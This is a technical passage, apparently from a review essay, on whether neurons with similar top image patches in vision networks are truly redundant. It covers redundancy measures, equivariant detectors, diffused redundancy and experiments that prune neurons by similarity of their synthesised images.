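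All these measures use only the images that activate a neuron strongly, and ignore what the network does with the activation. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found that the images with the highest activations are not always those for which the neuron is most useful. They therefore select images by relevance, the share of a class's score that a backward pass through the network assigns to the neuron. A neuron can then have a separate set of examples for each class it helps to predict.

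Relevance can show that two neurons with similar patches support different classes, but this doesn't prove that the network needs both. We could merge the two neurons in the merging example without loss even if they had completely different outgoing weights and so supported different classes, because only the proportionality of their activations matters.

### Stripes and curves

Dreyer and colleagues warn that their redundancy score measures semantic redundancy, which need not be functional. They give the example of zebra stripes and striped boarfish stripes, which a CLIP-type model may represent similarly, but which a classifier that has to distinguish the animals may use very differently.

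Suppose one neuron responds to zebra stripes and has outgoing weights of +1 to the zebra logit and −1 to the boarfish logit. Another responds to boarfish stripes and has the opposite weights. If someone merges them with c = 1 because their patches look alike, both of the merged neuron's outgoing weights become 1 − 1 = 0, and the network loses the evidence these neurons provided for telling the two animals apart.

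Dreyer and colleagues found a similar distinction in real networks when they compared two versions of ResNet-50. The less extensively trained version used a mop-like feature to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog whose coat looks like a mop. The other version was more accurate and had learned a feature specific to the Komondor. A person might well judge patches of mops and of Komondor coats to be redundant, but treating them as the same would return the more accurate network to using one feature for both.

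*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes families of such look-alikes in GoogLeNet, where many neurons are transformed copies of one another. One family has ten curve detectors, each responding to a curve at a different angle. Rotating an image moves the activation from one detector to another. In symbols, f(g · x) = g · f(x), where g on the left rotates the image x and g on the right rearranges the neurons.

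They also found colour detectors that respond to the same pattern in different hues, and pairs of neurons in which one responds to left-facing dog heads and the other to right-facing ones. Rotated copies are most common in the early layers and mirrored pairs in the middle ones. Copies at different scales also exist, but usually in different layers.

The next layers depend on the differences between the ten curve detectors, so nine of them can't be dismissed as unnecessary, even though someone labelling top patches could easily call them all "curves". A later curve detector has positive weights from earlier detectors with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation, so merging two opposite detectors would cancel much of its input. Other neurons combine several curve detectors to recognise a circle. Similarly, a neuron that recognises dog heads facing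 either way gets its input from both left-facing and right-facing detectors, and without the left-facing ones, for example, it would miss many left-facing heads.

Activations distinguish the copies much better than patches do if we compare them position by position. A curve usually has one orientation at a given position, so detectors for opposite orientations are rarely active there together. Their highest activations per image could still correlate, because a photograph with many curves tends to contain several orientations. This is another reason to calculate correlations over whole activation maps and not just over peaks.

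Olah and colleagues suggest a direct test in which we rotate images that activate one detector and check whether the other detectors respond as expected. For any pair of look-alike neurons, we can start by running the top patches of one, unrotated, through the other. If the second neuron hardly responds, the two are not duplicates, however similar their grids look.

Transformed copies are repetitive in a sense, because their weights follow the same pattern. Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated versions with shared weights. It learned many of the same families, including curve and fur detectors, although its accuracy was very poor, which they attributed to a lack of tuning. A network might therefore be able to store fewer independent weights for its curve detectors, but it would still need to compute all their activation maps.

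### Identical images within a class

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) measured how often neurons share top images in a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. For each ImageNet class, they took the five neurons in the penultimate layer with the largest average contribution to the class's logit. For each neuron, they found the five training images of that class that activated it most, and counted the images that neurons shared.

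Five neurons form ten pairs, and each pair can share at most five images, so the maximum total count of shared images is 50. The three classes with the highest counts were "badger", "king snake" and "groom", with between 24 and 28. If each neuron's five images were drawn at random from the roughly 1,280 training images in a class, the expected count would be about 0.2. Three of the five badger neurons had the same five images.

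Four of the five neurons for "groom" had very similar images. In earlier work, Singla and Feizi had asked five people whether each neuron's feature was core or spurious for the class, and taken the majority vote. The majority labeled three of the four similar neurons spurious and one core. The votes split 3–2 for three of these neurons and 4–1 for the other, so the different labels probably reflect disagreement between people rather than a difference between the neurons.

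Neuhaus and colleagues were mainly concerned that duplicates waste the labellers' time and leave less room for other features. When they looked at weighted combinations of neurons in the same network instead of single neurons, they found separate components in the "groom" class for brides, ceilings with lights, and trees. The highest count of identical images for any class fell to 10.

Counting identical images misses photographs that are merely similar, so they also measured the distance from each image to the closest of another neuron's five images. With all three distance measures they tried, the individual neurons had closer matches than the combinations did. They caution that these measures may not be meaningful for images that are far apart, since some were designed to compare distorted versions or copies of the same image.

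The count doesn't show that the network needs only one of the four groom neurons, because it covers a single class. A neuron's top five groom images may not be among its top images overall. The layer has 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes, and some neurons are important to several classes whose images look different. The four neurons could therefore respond most to the same groom images but to different images from other classes, much as A and B share their top three images. A photograph with an unusually prominent groom might also activate every neuron that contributes to the class, even if the neurons respond to different parts of the photograph.

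These neurons would be easy to test because they feed directly into the logits. One could estimate c for each pair over the whole training set, replace one neuron's activation with c times the other's, and count how many predictions change on held-out images from all 1,000 classes.

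## Do many look-alike neurons show that a network is too large?

Look-alike neurons are a reason to check whether a network is too large, but they don't show that it is. Some of them have different functions, and a network can have many surplus neurons that don't look alike. Even neurons that could be removed after training may have helped the network learn, or may still make it slightly more accurate.

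The inference from look-alike neurons to an oversized network needs three claims:

1. Neurons with similar top patches have nearly proportional activations.
2. If two neurons have nearly proportional activations, the network can lose one of them with little change in its output.
3. A network that can lose many neurons with little change in its output is too large.

The curve detectors and the zebra and boarfish stripes are counterexamples to claim 1. Claim 2 holds if someone adjusts the outgoing weights of the remaining neuron. Claim 3 depends on what "too large" means. An engineer who wants to run a trained network on a phone needs to know whether a smaller network could give the same outputs, while an engineer about to train a network needs to know whether a smaller one would learn the task equally well.

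The word "overparameterised" is also ambiguous. Here it means that a network has more parameters than it needs to represent the function it has learned. Researchers also use it for networks with far more parameters than training examples. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) uses it this way. By that standard, GoogLeNet is overparameterised whatever its neurons look like, because it has about five parameters per training image.

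### Surplus weights without surplus neurons

A network can have many more weights than it needs even if every neuron does something different. Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, started from the observation that filters trained on photographs tend to be smooth, so that neighbouring weights have similar values. They learned only some of the weights in each filter and calculated the rest with

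w = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹ w_α

where w_α holds the learned weights, K describes how similar the weights at the learned positions should be to one another, and k does the same for the learned positions and all positions in the filter. The constant λ stops the calculation from following the learned weights too closely. Two positions a distance d apart have similarity exp(−d²/2σ²), so nearby weights count most, and σ sets how smooth the filter is.

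A convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, lost almost no accuracy when it learned only 25% of its parameters this way. Denil and colleagues tested several kinds of network, and in the best case they could predict more than 95% of the weights with no loss of accuracy.

Each first-layer filter in the CIFAR-10 network had 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 weights. If a quarter of them were learned, each filter would have 48 learned weights and 144 calculated ones. The layer would still have all 48 of its filters, and they could all have different top patches, so nobody could detect this kind of surplus by comparing patches.

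In a single-layer model, they also predicted half the weights in each filter and doubled the number of filters, which left the number of learned parameters unchanged. Accuracy rose substantially. The model had more weights per neuron than it needed, but it benefited from more neurons.

### What happens when networks get wider

If surplus capacity leads to redundant neurons, widening a network should produce more of them, and it usually does. Casper and colleagues trained several architectures at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size. The wider networks were at least as accurate as the narrower ones. To measure how many units a network could lose, they ablated random units until 20% of its predictions changed. They also counted units whose activations were weighted sums of other units' activations, allowing for 5% unexplained variance.

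Doubling the width more than doubled both counts in nearly every experiment. The exceptions were the weighted-sum units in Inception-v3 and the removable units in ResNet-56 networks trained on random labels.

Even so, most of the added neurons may not be redundant. Suppose a layer grows from 100 neurons to 200 and its redundant neurons increase from 20 to 45. They have more than doubled, but 75 of the 100 additional neurons are not redundant. Casper and colleagues noted this possibility and found that the number of non-redundant neurons also grew with width.

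Their ablation test is also lenient, since a network that changes a fifth of its predictions no longer computes quite the same function. The test treats each position in an activation map as a separate unit, so it doesn't directly show how many whole channels one could delete.

Dreyer and colleagues found a similar trend using only patches. Larger and wider ImageNet networks, such as ResNet-101, had higher semantic redundancy scores than narrow ones. They suggest that additional neurons leave more room for redundancy, which could make a network more robust. However, the score would rise somewhat even if the neurons were unrelated, because it uses each neuron's closest match and a wider layer has more candidates. If we represent neurons by random directions in ten dimensions, the closest match typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 among 100 neurons and over 0.8 among 1,000.

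The same study also found that more than a hundred neurons in the penultimate layer of a well-trained ResNet-50 had patches related to dogs. The network may well need these look-alikes, because it has to distinguish more than a hundred dog breeds in ImageNet.

### Redundancy that patches don't show

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found large amounts of redundancy without looking for similar neurons. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the neurons in the penultimate layer, and trained a linear classifier on this subset for a new task. They then compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. The tasks were classifying 102 kinds of flower, 37 breeds of cat and dog, and the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

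The table gives the share of neurons that could be discarded at random while keeping 90% of the whole layer's accuracy. The two ViT networks are vision transformers.

| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
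| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

For ResNet-50, about 205 neurons were enough for CIFAR-10, but the flowers dataset required about 1,640. The network and its top patches were the same in both cases, so the number of surplus neurons depends on the task and can't be determined from the patches alone.

A subset of neurons can keep 90% of the layer's accuracy and still make many more errors. If the whole layer classifies 95% of images correctly, such a subset classifies 85.5% correctly, which means almost three times as many errors. Accuracy also fell mainly in a few classes, so neurons that seem unnecessary on average may matter a lot for some classes.

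Nanda and colleagues call this redundancy "diffused" because different random subsets of the same size performed about equally well. Random subsets with more than about 20% of the neurons in ResNet-50's layer also performed about as well as the same number of principal components, the weighted combinations of neurons that capture the most variance. The useful information was therefore spread across the layer, and no particular group of neurons was essential.

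A layer can be larger than it needs to be without containing any look-alikes. As an idealised example, suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each a different random mixture of the same ten independent features (ignoring ReLU). Almost any ten neurons determine the activations of the other 90, so we can delete those 90 without changing the network's output if we adjust the outgoing weights of the ten we keep. But the correlation between two neurons typically has a magnitude of only about 0.3, and even a neuron's closest match usually correlates with it at only about 0.7. Someone looking for pairs to merge would find none, although the layer has ten times as many neurons as it needs.

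Diffused redundancy depends on the layer's width. Nanda and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 with smaller penultimate layers, and the redundancy gradually disappeared. The version with eight neurons needed more than 90% of them to come close to the whole layer's accuracy. So redundancy can be a sign of a wide layer, but comparing the patches of two neurons at a time is a poor way to measure it.

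### How training changes the number of look-alikes

If the number of look-alikes measured only size, it would stay the same in networks of the same size. Dreyer and colleagues trained four architectures on a small part of ImageNet and varied the training without changing the number of neurons. Each cell below gives the redundancy score, in percent, before and after one change:

| Network | Adding drop-out | Adding a sparsity penalty | Replacing many classes with two |
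|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 84.3 → 83.4 | 84.4 → 44.8 | 83.6 → 95.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.9 → 89.6 | 89.1 → 70.7 | 88.3 → 93.8 |
| VGG-13 | 81.6 → 85.1 | 81.6 → 52.9 | 81.5 → 82.2 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 79.1 → 81.6 | 79.1 → 82.8 | 78.9 → 83.8 |

Drop-out sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training, in this case 40% of them. Since any neuron may be zeroed, it can help the network to represent the same thing in several neurons. With drop-out, both versions of VGG-13 became more redundant and their patches became clearer. The plain version's clarity score rose from 41.8% to 47.1%. The two ResNets hardly changed.

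Nanda and colleagues also found that diffused redundancy in ResNet-50 barely changed with drop-out at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8, or with a penalty designed to make neurons less correlated. So drop-out can produce look-alikes, but not in every architecture.

The sparsity penalty, which discourages large activations, had a much bigger effect. It lowered ResNet-34's score by almost 40 points, but the network may still have had just as many unnecessary neurons, because Dreyer and colleagues' score excludes neurons that have very little influence on the output. If the penalty silenced some of the duplicates, they would no longer count as look-alikes, even though they would be the easiest neurons to delete.

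The last column is better evidence for the link between look-alikes and surplus capacity. All four networks had higher scores when they only had to distinguish animals from objects than when they had to identify each class. An easier task presumably needs fewer distinct features, so a network of the same size has more room for repetition.

The initial weights also matter. Casper and colleagues compared AlexNets that differed only in how widely their random initial weights varied. With one choice, wider networks became much more resistant to ablation, but the correlations between their neurons increased only slightly. With another, the correlations increased much more and resistance to ablation increased much less. The networks with more correlated neurons would probably seem more oversized in a comparison of patches, but the others could lose more neurons without retraining.

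Adversarial training, a kind of robustness training, also increased diffused redundancy. The ResNet-50 with the look-alike badger neurons was trained this way, so the training may explain some of its look-alikes, and a standard network of the same size might have fewer.

### Capacity to learn and capacity to run

A trained network may be able to lose most of its parameters even if a smaller network trained from scratch would have performed worse. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained large networks, deleted their smallest weights, returned the remaining weights to their initial values and trained the reduced networks again. They found reduced networks that matched the original's accuracy after a similar amount of training, and some learned faster and became more accurate.

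According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network with random initial weights contains a much smaller one that can learn the task equally well by itself. This smaller network, called a winning ticket, succeeds because of the combination of its connections and their initial values. A wide network contains more possible combinations, so it may be more likely to include a good one.

Most of the weights may therefore be unnecessary even for training, if someone knows in advance which ones to keep. But the procedure identifies those weights by training the large network first. An engineer who sees many look-alikes in a trained network and starts with half as many neurons next time doesn't have that information, and may get a worse network.

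The experiment also deletes individual weights. A winning ticket could have all the original neurons, each with fewer connections, so its existence doesn't show that the original network had too many neurons.

### Do redundant neurons improve accuracy?

Claim 3 also fails if the redundant neurons do something useful together. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) give evidence that they do in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They trained wide networks and then, without retraining, set all but a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer to zero. About 100 of 512 neurons were enough to classify nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, and about 200 of 1,024 were enough for CIFAR-100.

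They call a subset of at least this size a clone. A linear formula can reproduce the whole layer's activations almost perfectly from those of a clone, and the remaining errors behave like independent noise. Because a clone is a group of neurons, its individual neurons need not resemble those of another clone.

By the standard of the training images, then, about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 layer was redundant. On new images, however, accuracy continued to improve as the subset grew. Doimo and colleagues compared the test error with that of 20 wide networks averaged together. Above the critical size, the difference shrank in proportion to

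1/√w

where w is the number of neurons kept. This is the pattern one would expect from averaging. If n measurements have independent errors with standard deviation σ, their average has an error of σ/√n. Cutting the layer from 512 neurons to 128 would therefore double the difference, although both versions classify the training images almost perfectly.

The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, and Doimo and colleagues present averaging over clones only as a possible mechanism. Clones appeared only when training used weight decay, which penalises large weights, and ran until the network made no errors on the training images. But Casper and colleagues found that widening AlexNets didn't reduce their accuracy even without explicit regularisation such as weight decay, so averaging over clones is unlikely to be the only reason wide networks work well. *An unsupervised tour through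 the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) still gives the same explanation, again using DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10.

Redundancy isn't always a sign of good generalisation either. Casper and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels, so the networks could only memorise the labels. The number of redundant units still more than doubled when the width doubled.

### What a count of look-alikes can say about size

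In a single network, the number of surplus neurons can be smaller or larger than the number of look-alikes. A hundred dog neurons may all be needed to tell breeds apart, while the layer of random mixtures could lose 90 of its 100 neurons even though no two of them are closely alike.

The number of look-alike neurons is more informative when we compare two networks that differ only in width. If the wider network has many more look-alikes but is no more accurate, the narrower one is probably large enough for the task, though we could infer almost as much from the two accuracies alone.

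A quicker check on a trained network is to keep random subsets of a layer's neurons, refit the next layer's weights to each subset and plot accuracy against the number of neurons kept. If the curve levels off early, the network can probably run with fewer neurons, whether or not any of them look alike. The plot should also show accuracy for each class, since the average can hide large losses in a few classes. Testing whether a smaller network could have learned the task equally well requires training one.

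## Does pruning neurons with similar preferred images preserve accuracy?

Pruning neurons with similar preferred images usually preserves accuracy if the pruning is moderate and the network trains for a while afterwards. It is much less clear that image similarity is the reason, because networks also recover well after losing randomly selected neurons. The two most direct experiments, from 2019 and 2022, compared images generated by activation maximisation. There seems to be no published study that groups neurons by their real top patches, removes neurons whose patches look alike, and reports the accuracy.

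### Grouping neurons by synthesised images

Qin, Yu and Liu (2019), in *Functionality-Oriented Convolutional Filter Pruning*, proposed a method with five steps:

1. Synthesise an image for every neuron by activation maximisation, starting from random noise.
2. In each layer, group the neurons with k-means clustering, which puts each image in the group whose average is closest to it, pixel by pixel. Neurons that resemble no others stay out of the groups and are safe from pruning.
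3. Rank the neurons in each group by how sensitive the network's loss is to their activation maps.
4. Delete the lowest-ranked neurons, taking about the same share from every group in a layer.
5. Retrain the network for 40 epochs (passes through the training data), a quarter of the original training.

They compared the results with those of Taylor pruning, which estimates how much the loss would change without each neuron and deletes the neurons with the smallest effect. The table gives accuracies in percent. ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-100 are subsets of ImageNet with 10 and 100 classes.

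| Network and images | Computation saved | Unpruned | Taylor, before retraining | Groups, before retraining | Taylor, after retraining | Groups, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 37.4% | 90.05 | 85.29 | 87.88 | 89.42 | 90.04 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 44.1% | 93.25 | 73.24 | 91.13 | 92.31 | 93.30 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 43.0% | 92.85 | 76.32 | 81.13 | 92.01 | 93.30 |
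| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 37.3% | 73.14 | 65.19 | 68.21 | 72.52 | 73.21 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet-10 | 63.0% | 93.76 | 24.37 | 25.13 | 93.12 | 94.34 |
| ResNet-32, ImageNet-10 | 32.9% | 88.31 | 81.03 | 81.25 | 85.12 | 88.25 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet-100 | 50.6% | 78.51 | 40.28 | 43.25 | 77.32 | 79.51 |
| ResNet-32, ImageNet-100 | 23.8% | 75.34 | 68.14 | 70.21 | 73.43 | 75.40 |

After retraining, every network pruned by groups was within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy or above it. Before retraining, pruning by groups kept accuracy 17.9 points higher than Taylor pruning did for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.2 to 4.8 points higher in the other seven rows.

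After retraining, the lead ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 points. The largest lead was for ResNet-32 on ImageNet-10, where the two methods had been almost level before retraining. Most of that difference arose during retraining, and the methods used different retraining schedules. The small test sets are another reason for caution. ImageNet-10 has 50 validation images per class, so VGG-16's lead of 1.2 points there amounts to about six images.

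*Demystifying Neural Network Filter Pruning* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier and shorter paper, went further and called retraining relatively unnecessary for networks pruned this way. That is plausible for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which lost only two points of accuracy. On ImageNet-10, the same architecture fell from 94% to 25%, so retraining was essential.

Part of the accuracy drop before retraining may be avoidable. The method deletes neurons without transferring their outgoing weights to the remaining neurons. As the merging example showed, this changes the next layer's sums even when a deleted neuron has an exact duplicate.

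Accuracy before retraining is also a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. Qin and colleagues' comparison includes a method based on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the filters in a layer. Vadera and Ameen (2021) explain in *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* that this method removes filters near that point, on the reasoning that the other filters already cover most of their information. It uses only the weights and no images.

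On CIFAR-10, the other method reduced a VGG-16's accuracy from 93.58% to 80.38%, a much larger fall than with the groups, but retraining raised it to 94.00%. This doesn't make it the better method, because it saved 35.9% of the computation, compared with 44.1% for the groups, and started with a slightly more accurate network. But the network recovered completely from a 13-point loss, so a good final result doesn't require a small initial loss.

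### What do the groups contribute?

About 93% of VGG-16's 4,224 convolutional neurons fell into 387 groups of roughly ten each. If the neurons in each group were interchangeable, the network would need only one from each group plus the 282 ungrouped neurons, or 669 in all. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Qin and colleagues kept 55% of the neurons, more than three times as many as that minimum. The experiment shows that the network can do without some neurons in these groups, but not that the neurons in a group duplicate one another.

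Pixel distance is also a crude measure of similarity. Suppose two images of black and white stripes are identical except that one is shifted by the width of a stripe. With black as 0 and white as 1, they differ by 1 at every pixel, so their mean squared difference is 1. A plain grey image differs from each by 0.5 at every pixel, so its mean squared difference from each is 0.25. By this measure, both striped images are closer to the grey one than to each other. This matters in early layers, where many neurons respond to stripes and edges, because activation maximisation can place the stripes anywhere.

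Some of the benefit may come from the ranking instead. Let A be a neuron's activation map and L the loss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *CNNPruner*, set out the reasoning behind Taylor pruning. Deleting the neuron sets A to zero, and a first-order approximation of the new loss is

L(A = 0) ≈ L(A) − (∂L/∂A) · A

so the estimated change is |(∂L/∂A) · A|, the gradient times the activation. Qin and colleagues start from the same approximation but rank neurons by the average size of the gradient alone. The two rankings can disagree. If one neuron has an activation of 0.1 and a gradient of 5, and another has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 1, the estimated changes are 0.5 and 10. Taylor pruning would delete the first neuron, and the gradient ranking would delete the second.

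The comparison in the table therefore changes both the grouping and the ranking. One could separate their effects by ranking all the neurons in each layer by gradient, without grouping them. Li and colleagues also note that the order of the least important neurons changes from one calculation to the next. They calculate it five times and treat a neuron with an unstable rank as a better candidate for deletion.

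Qin and colleagues do not report the most useful control, which would be to shuffle the neurons at random among groups of the same sizes and prune as before. Each group would still lose the same share of its neurons, but the neurons in a group would no longer have similar preferred images. If accuracy were the same as with the original groups, grouping neurons by image similarity would not have helped preserve it.

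They also synthesised images for a few surviving neurons repeatedly during retraining. After pruning by weight size, one neuron's image changed from a cat to a deer, while the images hardly changed after pruning by groups. They conclude that pruning by weight size damages the network's functions and that retraining has to rebuild them. The results fit this explanation, but they examined too few neurons to establish it. A neuron's image can also change when its behaviour barely does, because activation maximisation finds only one of possibly many images that excite it.

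### One neuron per group

Hubens, Mancas and colleagues (2022), in *Improve Convolutional Neural Network Pruning by Maximizing Filter Variety*, used a better measure of similarity. They also synthesised an image for each neuron, but fed these images to the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and grouped neurons by the resulting vectors. This makes the comparison less sensitive to the exact position of a stripe or an eye. They then kept one neuron from each group.

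Their comparison is also cleaner, because they ranked neurons in the same way with and without groups. One ranking used the size of the weights. The other, called movement pruning, favours neurons whose weights have grown during training on the new task. The networks started from ImageNet weights, and after pruning each layer Hubens and colleagues retrained them for three epochs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the groups added at three levels of pruning:

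| Dataset | VGG-16, weight size | VGG-16, movement | ResNet-18, movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.44 to 2.09 | 0.54 to 0.98 | 0.84 to 2.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.63 to 4.11 | 2.48 to 5.48 | 1.32 to 2.25 |
| Caltech-101 | −0.15 to 1.14 | 0.46 to 2.75 | 1.04 to 2.43 |

With ranking by weight size, ResNet-18 gained about one point on CIFAR-100 and less on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs in 101 categories. Only VGG-16 on Caltech-101 at the heaviest pruning showed no gain, with 79.03% compared with 79.18%. That difference is smaller than the variation among the three runs averaged for each figure. The gains on CIFAR-100 are too large to dismiss as noise.

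A pruning method can outperform another and still reduce accuracy, though. VGG-16, pruned by weight size within groups, had an accuracy of 58.7% on CIFAR-100 at the lightest pruning level and 39.3% at the heaviest.

In a further test, Hubens and colleagues pruned ResNet-18, reset the surviving weights to their pre-pruning values, and trained the network again. Using the groups improved accuracy by up to 2 points when ranking by weight size and by up to 5 points when ranking by movement. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on the retraining between layers, and it does seem to matter which neurons survive.

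Even if pruning preserves accuracy, the similarity of the neurons' preferred images may not be the reason. The engineer sets the number of k-means groups to the number of neurons to keep, whether or not the layer contains that many kinds of neuron. If a layer must shrink to a fifth of its size, the groups have five members on average, and many of those members may not be alike.

Random groups could also help if the ranking is poor. Hubens and colleagues point out that weight size is an unreliable guide in a network first trained on another task, because the weights largely reflect the old task. Keeping one neuron from each random group would reduce the effect of a bad ranking, since some low-ranked neurons would survive. Vadera and Ameen mention that in some layers of VGG-16, keeping the first k channels preserved accuracy better than deleting the filters with the smallest weights. However,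 the groups also helped movement pruning, which was designed for networks that move to a new task. Hubens and colleagues didn't test random groups, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

### A comparison with random deletion

In *Building Efficient ConvNets Using Redundant Feature Pruning*, Ayinde and Zurada (2018) came closest to running the missing control, but they grouped filters by the cosine similarity of their weights instead of by their preferred images. They kept one random filter from each group. For comparison, they deleted the same number of filters from each layer at random, regardless of group. They retrained both versions.

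The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network misclassified:

| Network | Computation saved | Unpruned | One filter per group | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.5% | 6.20% | 6.33% | 6.70% |
| ResNet-56 | 27.9% | 6.61% | 6.88% | 6.94% |
| ResNet-110 | 39.1% | 6.35% | 6.73% | 7.41% |

Pruning within groups of filters that have similar preferred images preserved accuracy better than random pruning in all three networks. It avoided about three quarters of the extra errors that random pruning caused in VGG-16, nearly two thirds in ResNet-110 and a fifth in ResNet-56. The absolute differences were small, at 37, 68 and 6 of the 10,000 test images, respectively. Even with more than half its filters removed at random, VGG-16 classified 93.3% of the images correctly after retraining.

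A final accuracy close to the original therefore isn't good evidence that someone deleted the right neurons. In Ayinde and Zurada's experiment, random deletion also benefited from the groups, which determined how many filters each layer would lose. The fifth convolutional layer of VGG-16 kept all its 256 filters, while the eleventh went from 512 to 59. Knowing which layers can lose many filters may be more useful than knowing which neurons are similar.

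The filters in each group were also less similar than the word "redundant" suggests. Ayinde and Zurada merged groups as long as the average cosine similarity between their filters exceeded 0.54, a threshold they chose because it gave the lowest test error. If two filters have a similarity of 0.54, the best multiple of one still leaves 71% of the other's squared length unexplained (1 − 0.54² ≈ 0.71), so retraining probably made up for a lot of lost information.

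A stricter threshold would have produced fewer candidates. Vadera and Ameen describe an earlier study in which similar filters were much rarer in convolutional networks than in fully connected ones.

Methods of this kind also differ in which filter they keep. *REPrune* (2020) keeps the filter closest to the group's average, and *CUP* (2019) keeps the one with the largest weights. If the filters were true duplicates, the choice would hardly matter, provided that the removed filters' outgoing weights were added to those of the remaining filter.

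### Using activations and real patches

Grouping neurons by correlated activations is more likely to reveal redundancy than grouping them by weights, according to *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

Chen and colleagues merged correlated filters to reduce a layer from 16 filters to 12, and report an accuracy of 99.17% after 40 epochs. Judging how much accuracy the merging lost requires a comparison with the 16-filter network after the same training. Handwritten digits are also an easy test. In one of their case studies, Li and colleagues removed 82 of the 96 filters from a network for the same task, ranking filters only by the estimated change in loss. Accuracy stayed above 98.5%, compared with 98.74% originally.

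The closest approach to real patches is a tool for inspecting networks during training, which Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018), in *DeepEyes*, describe. It takes random patches from the training images, each the size of a neuron's receptive field, and records how strongly every neuron responds. The similarity of neurons i and j is

φ = Σ min(aᵢ, aⱼ) / Σ max(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where the sums run over the sampled patches. The tool then plots the neurons as points, with similar ones close together, and Pezzotti and colleagues take many close points as a sign that the layer is too large.

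This measure covers ordinary patches as well as the top ones, so it avoids the main weakness of comparing grids. Neurons A and B from the earlier example, which had the same top three images, score only 24/60 = 0.4. Neurons C and D, which had no top-three images in common but almost the same activations, score 54/60 = 0.9. But the score is also lower when neurons differ in scale. If one neuron always outputs half as much as another, they score 0.5, although merging them would lose no accuracy.

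In their first example, a small network for handwritten digits, Pezzotti and colleagues concluded that the first layer was too large, partly because ten of its 20 filters hardly responded to any input and several others responded strongly to every input. Neither observation concerns whether filters prefer similar images. The network had trained for only 100 steps, so some of these filters might have become useful with more training.

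Several other methods use real images, but for different purposes:

- *Channel redundancy and overlap in convolutional neural networks with channel-wise NNK graphs* (2021) measures how often two channels treat the same images as neighbours. In the network it examines, most of the overlap is concentrated in a few channels, and one can check it by looking at the images.
- *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) groups neurons by their average activation for each class. A neuron for cats' ears and another for cats' whiskers could have nearly the same averages.
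- *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) groups the 300 strongest patches of a single filter to find out whether it responds to several things.
- *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024) asks people to judge neurons by their patches and prunes the irrelevant ones, but its aim is to remove artefacts and not to save computation.

Results from synthesised images may not carry over to patches. Grouping by patches could put a ski neuron and a snow neuron together, even though their synthesised images might look quite different. However, in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people predicted activations better from photographs than from synthesised images.

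A direct test would take little compute. One could group neurons by the CLIP vectors of their top patches, merge each group into one neuron with properly scaled outgoing weights, and measure accuracy before and after retraining. Repeating this with random groups of the same sizes would show how much grouping by patches helps. Grouping neurons by correlated activations instead would show whether patches have any advantage over correlations.

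### Training a small network from scratch

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2019), Liu and colleagues challenged the practice of training a large network and then pruning it. They trained the pruned architectures from new random weights. According to Vadera and Ameen, this worked at least as well as keeping the weights inherited from the large network when pruning had removed whole channels, but the inherited weights were better on ImageNet when it had removed individual weights.

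This does not necessarily contradict the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which a pruned network's initial weights matter, because Frankle and Carbin removed individual weights rather than whole neurons. Frankle and others later acknowledged that resetting weights to their initial values works badly in larger networks, and recommended resetting them to values from slightly later in training. They argued that random weights also work badly in larger networks when pruning exceeds about 30%.

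If Liu and colleagues are right about whole channels, an engineer could copy a pruned network's layer widths and ignore which neurons it kept. Their result fits Ayinde and Zurada's comparison, in which random deletion with the same layer widths came close to deletion by groups.

There are still good reasons to prune a trained network. Pruning is one way to find suitable layer widths, which have to be known before a smaller network can be trained from scratch. Retraining a pruned network can also take fewer epochs than starting again; Qin and colleagues needed a quarter of the original number. And for a new task with few images, the inherited weights may contain knowledge that the new images can't supply. Vadera and Ameen cite an experiment in which a network trained on ImageNet and then adapted to another task could be pruned to a smaller size than one trained on that task from scratch.

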